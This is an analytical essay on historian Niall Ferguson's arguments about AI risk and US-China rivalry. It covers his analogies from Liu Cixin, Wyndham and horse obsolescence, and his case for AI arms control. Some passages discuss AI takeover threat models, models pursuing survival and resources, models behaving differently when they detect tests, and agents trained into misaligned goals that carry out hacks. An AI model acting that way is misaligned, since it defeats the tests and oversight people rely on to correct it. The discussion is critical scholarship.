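# Niall Ferguson on AI risk and great-power rivalry

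## Ferguson's approach to history and his path to AI

Niall Ferguson (born 1964) is a Scottish-born historian of finance, empire and war, and a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University. He wrote his Oxford doctorate on business and politics in Hamburg during the German inflation, then published a history of the Rothschild bank and *The Pity of War* (1998), on the First World War. Television series accompanied two later books, *Empire* (2003), a broadly favorable account of British rule that drew heavy criticism, and *The Ascent of Money* (2008), a history of finance. He moved to Harvard in 2004 and left for Hoover in 2016.

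Ferguson has presented his views on AI to the public mainly as a columnist, for Bloomberg Opinion from June 2020 and for The Free Press, an American online publication, from June 2024. He also leads the Applied History Working Group, which the Hoover Institution launched in fall 2019 to bring historical research to policymakers. Since 2011 he has run Greenmantle, an advisory firm that sells political and economic forecasts to private clients. He is a historian rather than a computer scientist, and many of his arguments about AI rest on comparisons with earlier technologies, earlier rivalries and sometimes novels. The strength of those arguments depends a good deal on how well the comparisons fit AI.

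### Applied history and the test of an analogy

Applied history is the use of past cases to reason about present policy choices. The best-known statement of the approach is the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, which Ferguson and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2016. Mainstream historians, they wrote, start with a past event and explain it, while applied historians start with a present predicament and look for precedents that might suggest what will happen next or what to do. They wanted the White House to set up a Council of Historical Advisers, modeled on the Council of Economic Advisers.

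The work starts with a wide search for analogies. For the Islamic State, Allison and Ferguson collected 50 earlier groups that were similarly brutal and fanatical, including the Bolsheviks, and proposed to narrow the list by deciding which traits mattered most. The analyst then tests each candidate with what they call the May Method, after the historian Ernest May. The analyst writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draws a line down the middle, and lists similarities on one side and differences on the other. Anyone who cannot find three of each should consult a historian. The last step is counterfactual reasoning. Ferguson had argued in an earlier book, *Virtual History*, that every causal claim contains a "but for" question: would the same thing have happened without the supposed cause?

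The two-column sheet is not enough without that question. Elizabeth Samet, a professor of English at West Point, explains why in a review essay, Kritik Bakış's *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* (2026). She recalls Plutarch's list of four brilliant commanders who had all lost an eye. The resemblance is real, but a general can learn nothing from it, because losing an eye was not why any of them won battles. An analogy can support a policy conclusion only if the two cases share the causes that produced the outcome, not just striking features. That means identifying the cause in the old case, showing that it is present in the new one, and checking that no difference between the cases would stop it from having the same effect.

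Ben Bernanke's reading of the 2008 financial crisis comes close to meeting this standard. Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had studied the Great Depression and saw 2008 as a descendant of the classic banking panics. The financial system had changed a great deal since 1929, but panic was again causing the damage, so the lesson to respond quickly and forcefully still applied. The Vietnam War is the opposite case. Concessions at Munich in 1938 failed because Hitler wanted far more than the territory on offer. According to Samet in Kritik Bakış, some American leaders saw another Hitler in Ho Chi Minh, which made any accommodation look like appeasement. Both men were hostile leaders making demands, but the Americans had not shown that Ho had aims like Hitler's.

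Allison's best-known finding is a pattern he calls the Thucydides Trap. His team identified 16 cases in the last 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The count is a reasonable starting point for estimating risk, but a president cannot use it to judge which group the United States and China belong to until someone explains why four pairs of rivals avoided war.

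Academic historians also object to applied historians' choice of cases, rather than to their logic. According to The Panorama's *Of Hindsight and Foresight* (2024), applied historians write for presidents and other members of the policy elite, so they favor the postwar period and focus on war, diplomacy and grand strategy, a vocabulary that the academic field generally regards as problematic. This choice can affect their conclusions, because a historian who studies mostly statesmen is likely to find that statesmen caused events.

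Ferguson answers skeptics of applied history by saying that it makes money. At a Hoover Institution webinar in spring 2026, he argued that errors are punished faster in markets than in universities. He said Greenmantle attaches probabilities to its forecasts, grades every predictive statement once a year and aims to be right 66 to 75 percent of the time. The successes he listed included a pandemic warning in January 2020, an inflation warning in February 2021 and a December 2021 report predicting Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He also acknowledged that the firm wrongly expected a recession in 2023 and, in 2026, underestimated how long the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed. He thinks he misjudged the Brexit referendum because he had grown too close to David Cameron and George Osborne, who led the losing side. Greenmantle's reports are private and Ferguson picked the examples, so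 outsiders cannot check the firm's overall accuracy.

Two of his remarks at that event bear on his later arguments about AI. He said that, as a rule of thumb, analogies work better when the cases are close in space and time, and he called comparing Donald Trump to Augustus Caesar "a mug's game." He also described applied history as induction at scale, or pattern recognition in large data sets, and likened it to the work of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on protein folding. Pattern recognition alone doesn't answer the "but for" question. It can find features that tend to occur together, but showing which of them, if removed, would have changed the result requires a further argument.

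### Cold War II

Ferguson relies most on the analogy between the present US-China rivalry, which he calls Cold War II, and the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. As late as 2016, he thought a new cold war was a fringe fantasy and urged better relations with both Beijing and Moscow. He was incredulous when Allison told him about a forthcoming book, *Destined for War*. He recounts this in a March 2019 essay, "From Trade War to Tech War to Cold War," his part of Chang, Auslin and Ferguson (2019), *The Growth of Chinese Power and Influence*.

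Ferguson said at the 2026 webinar that Greenmantle had reached this view a little earlier. In a March 2018 report, the firm predicted a divorce in "Chimerica," the word that he and the economist Moritz Schularick had coined for the intertwined Chinese and American economies. The firm went further after noticing that a world map drawn around the Chinese telecoms company Huawei looked like a Cold War map, and that China was spending more on imported semiconductors than on imported oil. Technology was central to the rivalry, and Ferguson says the firm was writing about an AI race as early as 2018. By December 2019 he was confident enough to date the start of the new cold war, writing, "Future historians will say it was in 2019." The line drew a rebuttal in Quillette's *Will There Be a New Cold War with China?* (2020).

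In the 2019 essay, Ferguson lists features of the US-Soviet rivalry that recur between the United States and China. Two superpowers are divided by ideology, each projects economic power abroad, and they compete in an arms race and a technology race that by then included 5G networks, AI and quantum computing. He also lists three differences. China matched the United States in gross domestic product, which the Soviet Union never did. The US and Chinese economies depended on each other, whereas US-Soviet trade was minimal. Between 350,000 and 400,000 Chinese students and 2.3 million Chinese immigrants were living in America, while the number of Soviet citizens there had always been tiny.

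Ferguson keeps the comparison but takes these differences as reasons for more worry. In a 2023 Hoover Institution interview, he pointed out that the Soviet economy peaked at 44 percent of the size of the American economy, while China's overtook it in 2014 after adjustment for price levels. He added that close social and economic ties make spying easier. He compared the war in Ukraine to the Korean War, as the first hot war of the new contest, and said a crisis over Taiwan would be its Cuban Missile Crisis, probably within the decade. In *Most threatening when weak?* (2021), written for the *Times Literary Supplement*, he had gone further and suggested that Taiwan could combine the Berlin, Cuban and Middle Eastern crises, because it has Berlin's symbolic weight, Cuba's geography and, thanks to its chip factories, the Middle East's economic importance.

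Ferguson has adjusted his cold war thesis to fit events. In 2019 he called proxy wars the worst feature of the first Cold War and saw little sign of their return. By 2026 he was telling the webinar audience to expect several of them in a cold war. He may have learned from the war in Ukraine, which his firm anticipated. But his analogy is hard to disprove because he treats the absence of proxy wars as a welcome difference and their arrival as confirmation.

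Odd Arne Westad, a historian of the Cold War now at Yale, is the most persistent critic of the comparison. His bluntest phrase for it, "terminological laziness," appears in The Japan Times' *America's Cold Warriors hold key handling China* (2019). In *Has a New Cold War Really Begun?*, Westad argues that the world is no longer divided between two powers and that ideology is no longer at the center of the conflict. If those two conditions made the Cold War what it was, the label is misleading without them.

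Westad prefers to compare the present with the years before 1914, a parallel he develops in his book *The Coming Storm* (2026). The Globalist's *2026 Looks Awfully Like 1914* (2026) summarizes it. In his comparison, China resembles a rising Germany and the United States resembles Britain, tired of a trading system it had created and turning to tariffs. Several great powers compete, new weapons arrive quickly, and leaders are reluctant to compromise. Westad considers the Cold War more stable and predictable than the years before 1914. He too singles out Taiwan, which he compares to Alsace, Bosnia and Belgium combined.

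In the 2021 essay, Ferguson cites Nigel Inkster, a former British intelligence officer, who thinks economic interdependence is the biggest difference from the Cold War and that Britain and Germany before 1914 might be a better comparison. Ferguson infers that heavy trade may not prevent war now, since it did not then. Papers at a "Cold Wars" symposium he chaired at the Hoover Institution (2024) also discussed the pre-1914 comparison. He defends the Cold War name briefly, saying that the two world wars were not identical either, yet nobody argues about what to call them.

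That defense justifies the name but gives much less support to a forecast or a policy. The first Cold War ended without a direct war between the superpowers and left behind a set of arms control treaties, whereas the rivalries of 1914 led to a world war. Someone reasoning from the Cold War can copy its successful restraint, but 1914 mostly offers mistakes to avoid. Westad does recommend great-power compromise, including mutual assurances over Taiwan, so he and Ferguson disagree less about policy than about what to call the rivalry.

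### Catastrophe and science fiction

Ferguson wrote *Doom: The Politics of Catastrophe* during the Covid-19 pandemic and published it in May 2021. It is a history of disasters, from plagues and earthquakes to wars. His first lesson is that disasters do not come in cycles. Many follow power laws, in which small events are common, enormous ones are rare and no size is typical, so the past is little help in predicting when the next one will come. Ferguson also rejects the line between natural and man-made disasters, since the toll of an earthquake depends on where people have built their cities and how their governments respond. He thinks the fatal error often occurs well below the top of an organization. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around one in a hundred, while its managers put it at one in a hundred thousand.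 He advises being generally paranoid and reacting quickly instead of drawing up elaborate plans for one particular disaster. Damon Linker, reviewing the book in the *New York Times*, found much of it brilliant despite some puzzling gaps, while David Aaronovitch in *The Times* called its theory "nebulous."

Ferguson discusses AI only briefly in *Doom*. In the closing chapter, he includes it among several technologies that might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Berkeley researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, or AI that exceeds the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Ferguson borrows an example in which people instruct a machine to stop climate change and it concludes that the best way is to get rid of the people. He had therefore cited Yudkowsky's warning two years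 before making it the main subject of his April 2023 Bloomberg column.

Extinction is an awkward topic for an applied historian, because there is no earlier case to consult. Ferguson fills the gap with fiction. He told the 2026 webinar that history cannot be used to predict the next technological breakthrough, so Greenmantle adds what he calls the science fiction variable. He drew on fiction before he became interested in chatbots. In *America and China Are Entering the Dark Forest*, a July 2020 column, he said he had picked up the idea of a new cold war partly from binge-reading Chinese science fiction. Novels are good for widening the range of things a reader is prepared to imagine, but they are poor evidence about causes, because a novelist decides what causes what.

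### Kissinger's influence

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, shaped Ferguson's thinking on both China and AI. Ferguson is his biographer. He published the first volume in 2015 and was still completing the second in 2023. When Ferguson began to suspect that a cold war had started, he asked Kissinger about it at a conference in Beijing in November 2019, and Kissinger replied that they were "in the foothills of a cold war." A year later Kissinger said they had reached the mountain passes, and by 2022 he expected the new cold war to be more dangerous than the old one. Ferguson has said that he bases his view partly on these judgments. They are valuable because Kissinger helped to run the first Cold War, but they do not replace the comparison of causes.

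Kissinger became interested in AI in his nineties. A talk about a program that had mastered the board game Go led him to write "How the Enlightenment Ends" for *The Atlantic* in 2018. He worried that machines would reach conclusions they could not explain, and that people would come to depend on answers without reasons. As Ferguson recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Kissinger feared that the achievements of the Enlightenment might "go the way of the Incas," who had faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. Ferguson used a similar image in 2023, when he compared AI to an alien arrival.

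*The Age of AI* (2021), which Kissinger wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, developed the worry further. They asked whether knowledge is advancing or receding when a program learns and applies a model that no human can understand. The book came out a year before ChatGPT made large language models familiar. These AI systems are trained on vast amounts of text to continue it, and today's chatbots and AI agents are built on them. Ferguson reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement* and linked to his review in 2026 in a passage on how AI would change warfare.

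In October 2023, weeks before he died at the age of 100, Kissinger published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs* with Allison. The essay is applied history of the kind Allison and Ferguson had recommended. Kissinger and Allison drew on the nuclear age to argue that Washington and Beijing should begin talks on limiting the dangers of AI, and then explained where the precedent fails. Private companies rather than governments are building the technology, digital systems are far easier to copy and hide than missiles, and AI moves too fast for negotiations that last for years.

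Ferguson took up the cause, and by 2026 he was applying it to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. His June 2026 paper opens with Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) and borrows the form of its title. In it, Ferguson complains that nobody of Kissinger's breadth is around to write the equivalent book about AI.

### Main writings on AI, 2021–2026

- May 2021: *Doom: The Politics of Catastrophe*, book
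- 2021–22: review of *The Age of AI*, *Times Literary Supplement*
- April 9, 2023: "The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them," column, Bloomberg Opinion
- June 2, 2026: *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, working paper, Hoover Institution
- October 2026: essay on the cost of the US-China AI race, *Foreign Affairs*

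## AI as an alien intelligence, and the ways it might harm people

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, Ferguson (2023) urged Bloomberg's readers to take the warning seriously. As he summarized it, people are close to creating an AI more intelligent than themselves that neither does what they want nor cares about them, and they would lose any conflict with it. Ferguson described Yudkowsky's remedy as a complete global moratorium on AI development, though Yudkowsky's proposal in *Time* was slightly narrower, that governments indefinitely halt large training runs worldwide.

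An open letter circulating at the same time called for a milder measure, a six-month pause on models more powerful than existing ones. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 15,000 others had signed it. Ferguson thought six months far too short to build an international regulatory framework. He gave Yudkowsky's freeze about as much chance as the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear research under international control. He accepted that the danger might be real, but rejected both remedies and offered none of his own. He later discussed the column on The Spectator's podcast episode *Why AI won’t kill you and what Sam Altman got wrong*.

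Ferguson quoted several of Yudkowsky's critics. Matt Parlmer, who founded a machine-tool firm, dismissed the "hardline anti-AI cultists" and said a shutdown would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, had used AI to make a children's book for his son and wanted time to experiment. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how much anyone would have learned from a six-month pause in social media in 2006, and whether Chinese companies would join a pause now. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had written a book in defense of AI, about half of it generated by AI. Ferguson summarized Hoffman's position as a request to trust the ethical developers, because restraining them would leave the work to the bad guys.

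Ferguson replied that AI's defenders all seemed to be heavily invested in it, and that most of them admitted there was some risk. He called himself disinterested, saying that he owned no AI investments and that no AI could write a better biography of Kissinger than he could. The charge of self-interest is the weaker part of his reply, because he gave no evidence that Thompson or Cowen had such investments, and Cowen's questions need an answer whoever asks them. Self-interest can also encourage warnings about AI. In his September 2026 column *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson remarked that talk of doom used to help Anthropic raise money. The admission of risk matters more, because optimists who concede some danger have to explain why it is small enough to accept.

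Ferguson proposed that large language models have "inhuman intelligence," which people have designed and trained to sound human. He drew on the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, whom he quoted on how ChatGPT builds an essay one word at a time, and on a long report by Microsoft researchers about GPT-4's abilities, which led him to conclude that the model was much smarter than he was. The term is a fair warning against inferring a humanlike mind from humanlike prose, but it leaves open whether the system is hostile. Ferguson turned to novels to address that question.

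### War between civilizations

The aliens of the title come from Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which the ruthless and technologically superior Trisolarans set out to invade Earth. Liu's "cosmic sociology" has two axioms. Survival is the primary need of every civilization, and civilizations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Liu adds a "chain of suspicion," in which neither side can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. He also adds a "technological explosion," in which a weak civilization may suddenly overtake a strong one, so waiting is dangerous. Liu's characters deduce that the safest course is to destroy any civilization they discover. Ferguson took the lesson to be that the aliens have to destroy us unless we destroy them first, and said that people were now building the aliens.

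Liu's axioms about survival and expansion only partly fit AI. Evolution gave living things a drive to survive, whereas a model has whatever drives its training produced. Even without a survival drive, a system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to stay in operation, because it would achieve more of that goal. It would also have a reason to expand, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources. But both arguments assume that the system already pursues long-term goals of its own.

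The chain of suspicion is the part of Liu's argument that applies least well to AI. His civilizations are light-years apart and cannot examine each other, whereas an AI developer chooses a model's training data, can run the same model through thousands of tests, and can retrain it or switch it off. People can therefore reduce their uncertainty in ways that Liu's characters cannot, although inspection has limits. A developer can read every number inside a model without understanding what the numbers do together, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. The technological explosion applies best, because if a model's abilities jump between one version and the next, tests on the old version may no longer be a good guide.

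Ferguson also leaves out how the novel ends. Its hero stops the invasion by threatening to broadcast the location of the Trisolarans' planet to the rest of the galaxy, which would also expose Earth. This example of deterrence would have suited Ferguson's later arguments about arms control better than the lesson he drew.

### A model that reads about climate change

Ferguson next compared AI to the carnivorous plants in John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* (1951). In the novel, people farm the plants for their oil and control them easily until most of humanity goes blind. The plants then become deadly because people have lost the advantage of sight, not because the plants have become cleverer or more hostile. This is a better analogy for AI than Liu's aliens in one respect, since it starts with a useful product that people make and depend on. It raises the question of what would happen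 to a society full of AI systems if a war or a cyberattack disabled the people who supervise them.

Ferguson argued that GPT-4 or its successor might "turn triffid" because people are feeding it all the world's data, and much of that data consists of warnings from the most respectable sources that man-made climate change threatens the world. In his account, the model's obvious solution would be to get rid of humans, which would also save energy for training later models.

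The version in *Doom* was more plausible because people had told the machine to stop climate change, whereas in the column the machine gets its goal from reading. A model trained to predict text learns what people write about climate change, but that does not commit it to doing anything about it. Its training data also contains an enormous amount of writing against mass murder. If reading a claim were enough to create a goal, the model would acquire thousands of conflicting goals.

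Training can still produce dangerous goals by other means. Developers take a model that predicts text and train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks, and it may learn to pursue success in ways they did not want. In a *Financial Times* article excerpted in the blog post *Wednesday 7 October, 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, blames a series of hacks by AI agents on training that leads them to choose goals misaligned with those of humans. On this account, the danger comes from what developers reward, so even a model that had never read about the climate could have the same problem.

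Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the climate step either. He argues that developers don't know how to make an AI care about people, and that a superhuman system that doesn't care will use the world's resources for whatever it does want. People would die because they were in the way or because the system had another use for what keeps them alive. Critics can dispute whether developers will still not know how to make an AI care by the time such a powerful system arrives. That is a harder question than whether GPT-4 would kill people to protect the environment, so Ferguson's example makes Yudkowsky easier to dismiss than he should be.

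### Manipulation and civil conflict

Ferguson thought the most likely danger was that AI, by mimicking people, would drive them "individually insane and collectively into civil war." He cited a Belgian father of two who killed himself after weeks of talking about his climate fears with a chatbot built on GPT-J, an open-source model. He also quoted his Hoover colleague Manny Rincon-Cruz, who said that language models manipulate us rather than atoms or bits. Ferguson expected people to use language models for bad purposes and tear themselves apart. He did not expect GPT-5 to "decide" to wipe people out.

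This danger requires neither an alien mind nor superintelligence, so it could arrive much sooner than the one Yudkowsky describes. It also differs in that people cause the harm, and a perfectly obedient model could make it worse by carrying out their instructions well. This part of the argument depends on how human the output sounds, so Ferguson's title and his talk of inhuman intelligence add little to it.

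Ferguson's warning about deepfakes was also the one that could be tested soonest. He ended by telling anyone who could not foresee how GPT-4 would be used to "flood the zone" with deepfakes in 2024 to email Yudkowsky, and to make sure it was really him who replied. After that year's elections, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide, collected by *Wired*. About half involved no intent to deceive, such as campaigns using AI to translate speeches. In the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the people responsible could have made similar content cheaply without AI. They concluded that demand for misinformation mattered more than supply.

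AI-made political content appeared in 2024, as Ferguson had predicted, but these cases don't show the flood or the political breakdown that he feared. A collection of known cases may miss successful deceptions, and it cannot measure private conversations with chatbots, which were the subject of Ferguson's Belgian example. He had a better case for individual harm than for civil war, though a single suicide cannot establish how often chatbots cause such harm.

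In his June 2026 paper, Ferguson cited an analysis by the journalist John Burn-Murdoch suggesting that language models narrow the range of popular opinion, whereas social media polarizes or fragments it. If so, chatbots might calm the political conflict that Ferguson expected them to inflame. His worry has since moved to historical truth. In *The Death of History* (July 2026), Ferguson and Levin warned that the tools that once exposed Holocaust denial are powerless against AI and the algorithm. Both claims could be true, because a chatbot may pull most of its users toward conventional opinions while other people use AI to produce propaganda for social media.

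### People and horses

The analogy Ferguson now uses most, the decline of horses, comes from Matthew Lowenstein, a historian of China's economy at the Hoover Institution. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief had already used it in 1966 to warn about automation. His warning seemed to be coming true when American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, but unemployment's long upward trend ended there.

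Lowenstein gave a more detailed history and drew a more alarming conclusion. In an interview about his 2023 paper, *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, he explained that technology increased demand for horses for most of the roughly 6,000 years people have kept them. Railways replaced horses on long routes, but at first they carried so many more people and goods that the extra demand for short-distance hauling more than made up for the loss. Observers who had expected canals, railways or bicycles to replace the horse were wrong. But by about 1920, machines could do almost everything a horse did, and do it better, so economic growth no longer created work for horses.

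Lowenstein's main point is about opportunity cost, or what someone gives up by using a resource one way rather than another. People like horses, but not enough to set aside huge areas of land forever to feed animals they no longer need. A superintelligence with its own goals would have the same incentive to take resources that people need, even if it didn't wish them harm. Lowenstein therefore recommends dramatically slowing or halting the development of advanced AI.

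In his 2026 paper, Ferguson gives figures for the decline in horses. The American farm horse population peaked at roughly 20 million between 1910 and 1920 and fell to 1.6 million in 1974, a drop of 92 percent. The British figures, unlike the American ones, compare different populations. He gives 3.3 million for all horses in the United Kingdom in 1911 and 21,000 for horses still working in British agriculture in 1965. He calls the decline 98 percent, but those two numbers make it more than 99 percent. The 98 percent may well come from a separate count of farm horses, since a fall of that size to 21,000 implies a starting figure of about one million.

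Focusing on farm horses also makes the collapse look more complete than it was. The graph in Lowenstein's paper, which includes ponies and donkeys, shows the American population peaking above 25 million in 1920 and falling to about 3 million by 1970. Ferguson says the United States has roughly 7 million horses today because people are fond of riding. The population partly recovered once Americans were rich enough to keep horses for pleasure. But the horses still depend on their owners' affection, and Lowenstein worries about people depending on AI in the same way.

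Economists reply that new technology has always created jobs as well as destroying them. Ferguson quotes Greg Ip of the *Wall Street Journal*, who says that technology makes some of the remaining workers more productive, creates new businesses, and lowers prices, leaving consumers money to spend on other things. Cash machines, for instance, did not eliminate bank tellers, though Ferguson answers that smartphones probably did. The economist Steven Davis expects any AI shock to be more geographically spread out than the shock of Chinese imports after 2001, and so less painful.

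The evidence that AI is causing job losses is thin so far. Ferguson cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 6 percent in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, or 16 percent after controlling for other variables. Critics say the study does not properly separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other factors, such as changes in interest rates. Ferguson concedes that mass unemployment has yet to occur and may never do so.

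A more theoretical reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing time can produce either $1,000 worth of drug design or ten person-hours of bookkeeping. Using it for bookkeeping means giving up the $1,000, so the owner gains by hiring a human bookkeeper for less than $100 an hour. Seb Krier, whom Ferguson also quotes, argues that people keep a comparative advantage as long as a human working with an advanced AI does even slightly better than the AI alone. Ferguson objects that Krier doesn't specify how long that will last.

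Comparative advantage guarantees that work has some value, but not that it pays enough to live on. If computing became so plentiful that the best use of an hour of computing was worth only $10, the bookkeeper in the example could charge no more than $1. A World Economic Forum article (2015) describes the horse in similar terms, as no longer worth its feed and care at the margin. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, reports that the horse was among the most common objections to his argument that AI would not make human labor worthless. Some of his critics accepted that labor would keep some value but still expected wages to fall.

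But horses owned nothing, and their owners stopped feeding and breeding them when it no longer paid. People own land and shares, and they can vote to tax the profits of machines and distribute the money. Cheap machine labor alone therefore would not do to people what it did to horses. People would also have to lose control of the resources that machines produce, either to a small group of owners or to the AI itself. Lowenstein, writing about superintelligence, assumes that the AI takes control. Ferguson uses Lowenstein's analogy to discuss jobs, where that assumption doesn't automatically hold.

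Ferguson stretches the idea further when he says that falling fertility does not surprise him, because people may sense that they are becoming obsolete and have fewer children. Birth rates in many rich countries fell below replacement level in the 1970s, half a century before ChatGPT. The decline would have happened without ChatGPT, so this explanation fails the "but for" test that Ferguson recommends to other historians.

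The horse passage shows how much his opinion of AI has changed. In 2023 he wrote that it did not threaten his livelihood. Three years later he found it "quite plausible" that he was essentially a mid-twentieth-century horse. By then, Google's Gemini was writing sophisticated historical articles very quickly, and AI forecasting systems were matching the best human forecasters. Since his firm sells forecasts, he can no longer say he has no stake in the matter.

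### Harari's doom and Musk's utopia

Ferguson has been harsh about other people's prophecies. In *The Doom Nexus* (Ferguson, March 2025), he reviewed *Nexus*, a history of information networks by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, and accused Harari of basing his alarm about AI on shallow scholarship. He also concluded that Harari's earlier books had sold because of their doom-mongering, first about climate change and then about information technology, rather than their history. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* also questioned the history in *Nexus*, calling the book entertaining and at times illuminating but saying its story "doesn't withstand much scrutiny."

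In August 2026 Ferguson criticized the opposite prediction, that AI will bring abundance. Musk had told *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, and that robots would then supply more than anyone could consume. Money would be unnecessary, he said, and work would be optional, like growing your own vegetables. Musk credited these ideas to Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent "Minds" run a society without scarcity. In *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, Ferguson (2026) complained about Banks's politics, sarcastic characters and cartoonish villains, which have little bearing on the economics of AI. More relevantly, he objected that Banks assumes AI will produce limitless abundance and share the priorities of humans and many similar species. Ferguson considers both very unlikely.

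Ferguson somewhat oversimplifies both Musk and Iain Banks. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) reports that Musk also sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots murdering everyone. In *cultural critique commencing*, the critic Paul Graham Raven, who is rereading all of Banks's science fiction, says that few authors show the ragged edges of their utopia so thoroughly, and that a reader has to overlook a lot to take the Culture as a model. This criticism applies more to Musk, who called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in 2018, according to Carroll's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*.

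Ferguson takes Yudkowsky seriously, considers Harari a poor historian and doubts Musk's paradise. These positions don't contradict each other, but his reasons for them are harder to reconcile. Harari also describes AI as an alien intelligence and fears that it will manipulate people and damage democracy, which is close to what Ferguson wrote in 2023. Ferguson may have a good case against Harari's scholarship, but his own column based its alarm on novels and one suicide, not on deeper historical research.

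The horse analogy also conflicts with his attack on Musk. Horses lost their place because machines made transport and farm work much cheaper, and the machines' owners grew richer. If AI makes people redundant in the same way, it should make somebody very rich. Ferguson could answer that the abundance will have limits, or that most people won't share in it. Either answer would be reasonable, but his disagreement with Musk would then be mostly about how much machines will produce and who will get it, and much less about whether AI can do nearly all human work.

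### Fiction as evidence

Ferguson says nobody can understand AI's potential impact without reading science fiction. He recommends at least William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, with its malignant corporate supercomputers, and Ted Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects," in which people raise or abuse childlike AIs. He says these books cover the full range of imaginable outcomes. Chiang's story raises the possibility that people will mistreat AI, which a reader who knew only *The Terminator* might not consider.

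A range of outcomes does not show how likely each one is, and Ferguson is inconsistent about when a novel's assumptions count against it. He faults Banks for filling the universe with civilizations, which he says probably requires breaking the laws of physics. Liu's cosmic sociology also depends on a crowded universe, yet Ferguson drew his main lesson about AI from it without raising the objection. It would be fairer to judge both writers by the parts of their work that apply to AI, asking how Banks's Minds came to care about people and, for Liu, why a machine would want to survive and expand.

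In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore asks a similar question about stories of robot uprisings. She is interested in what they leave out, namely how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them.

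## Two AI races and the case for arms control

By 2026 Ferguson was writing less about the goals an AI might have and more about the people racing to build it. In his June working paper, he describes one race between about five American companies and another between the United States and China. Almost nothing restrains either race except money and physical limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity. He argues that Anthropic's model Mythos has given attackers an edge in cyberspace, and that only the United States has it. He compares this to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from August 1945 to August 1949. A Chinese leader who fears an American cyberattack therefore has a reason to act first, and the obvious target is Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC. Ferguson concludes that both governments need détente now, based on arms control that covers AI. Less competition between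 the superpowers would also give the companies less reason to behave like gangsters.

He proposes that the companies make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because criminals, lunatics and adversaries are certain to use them. He also proposes that the United States and China create a non-proliferation regime for Mythos-level models, similar to the nuclear one of the late 1960s. Eight days after the paper appeared, The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) took up his point about the two races.

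### The five families

Ferguson compares the leading AI companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, who fight over the new and enormously profitable market in narcotics. He describes regulators as being as helpless as the FBI was against the Mafia in the 1950s and 1960s. Most of his evidence concerns the US government. In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a federal body to regulate AI. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top lab earns. On June 2, the date on Ferguson's paper, Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

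Ferguson is largely right about the federal government but too dismissive of Europe. He doubts that EU regulation can have much effect when Europe has only one real AI company. But the EU's AI Act also covers American companies that sell their models in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them or restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

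He is most suspicious of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 50 large organizations access to Mythos and $100 million in credits to use it. Anthropic presented this as a precaution to protect important software. Ferguson calls it a threat to Anthropic's rivals, like the moment in *The Godfather* when the Tattaglia family is about to take over the drug trade. The exclusion of OpenAI supports his reading, but Anthropic also gave Google, a direct competitor, access to its best model, which makes the reading less convincing.

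Ferguson says that either Michael Corleone or "the Feds" must bring order, and wonders whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is Michael, who ends the war by winning it. The two endings are very different, because a company that had beaten all its rivals would face even less restraint. The real Mafia families had a Commission to settle disputes, but by Ferguson's account their wars lasted until federal trials broke it up in the mid-1980s. His precedent therefore supports law enforcement over an agreement among the companies, unless a government can enforce the agreement.

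### Mythos and the atomic monopoly

Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, that let an attacker crash any computer running it. It also linked several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take total control of a machine. Ferguson relies on Naveen Krishnan's argument that such a model favors attackers, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender must find and patch every flaw before an enemy finds one.

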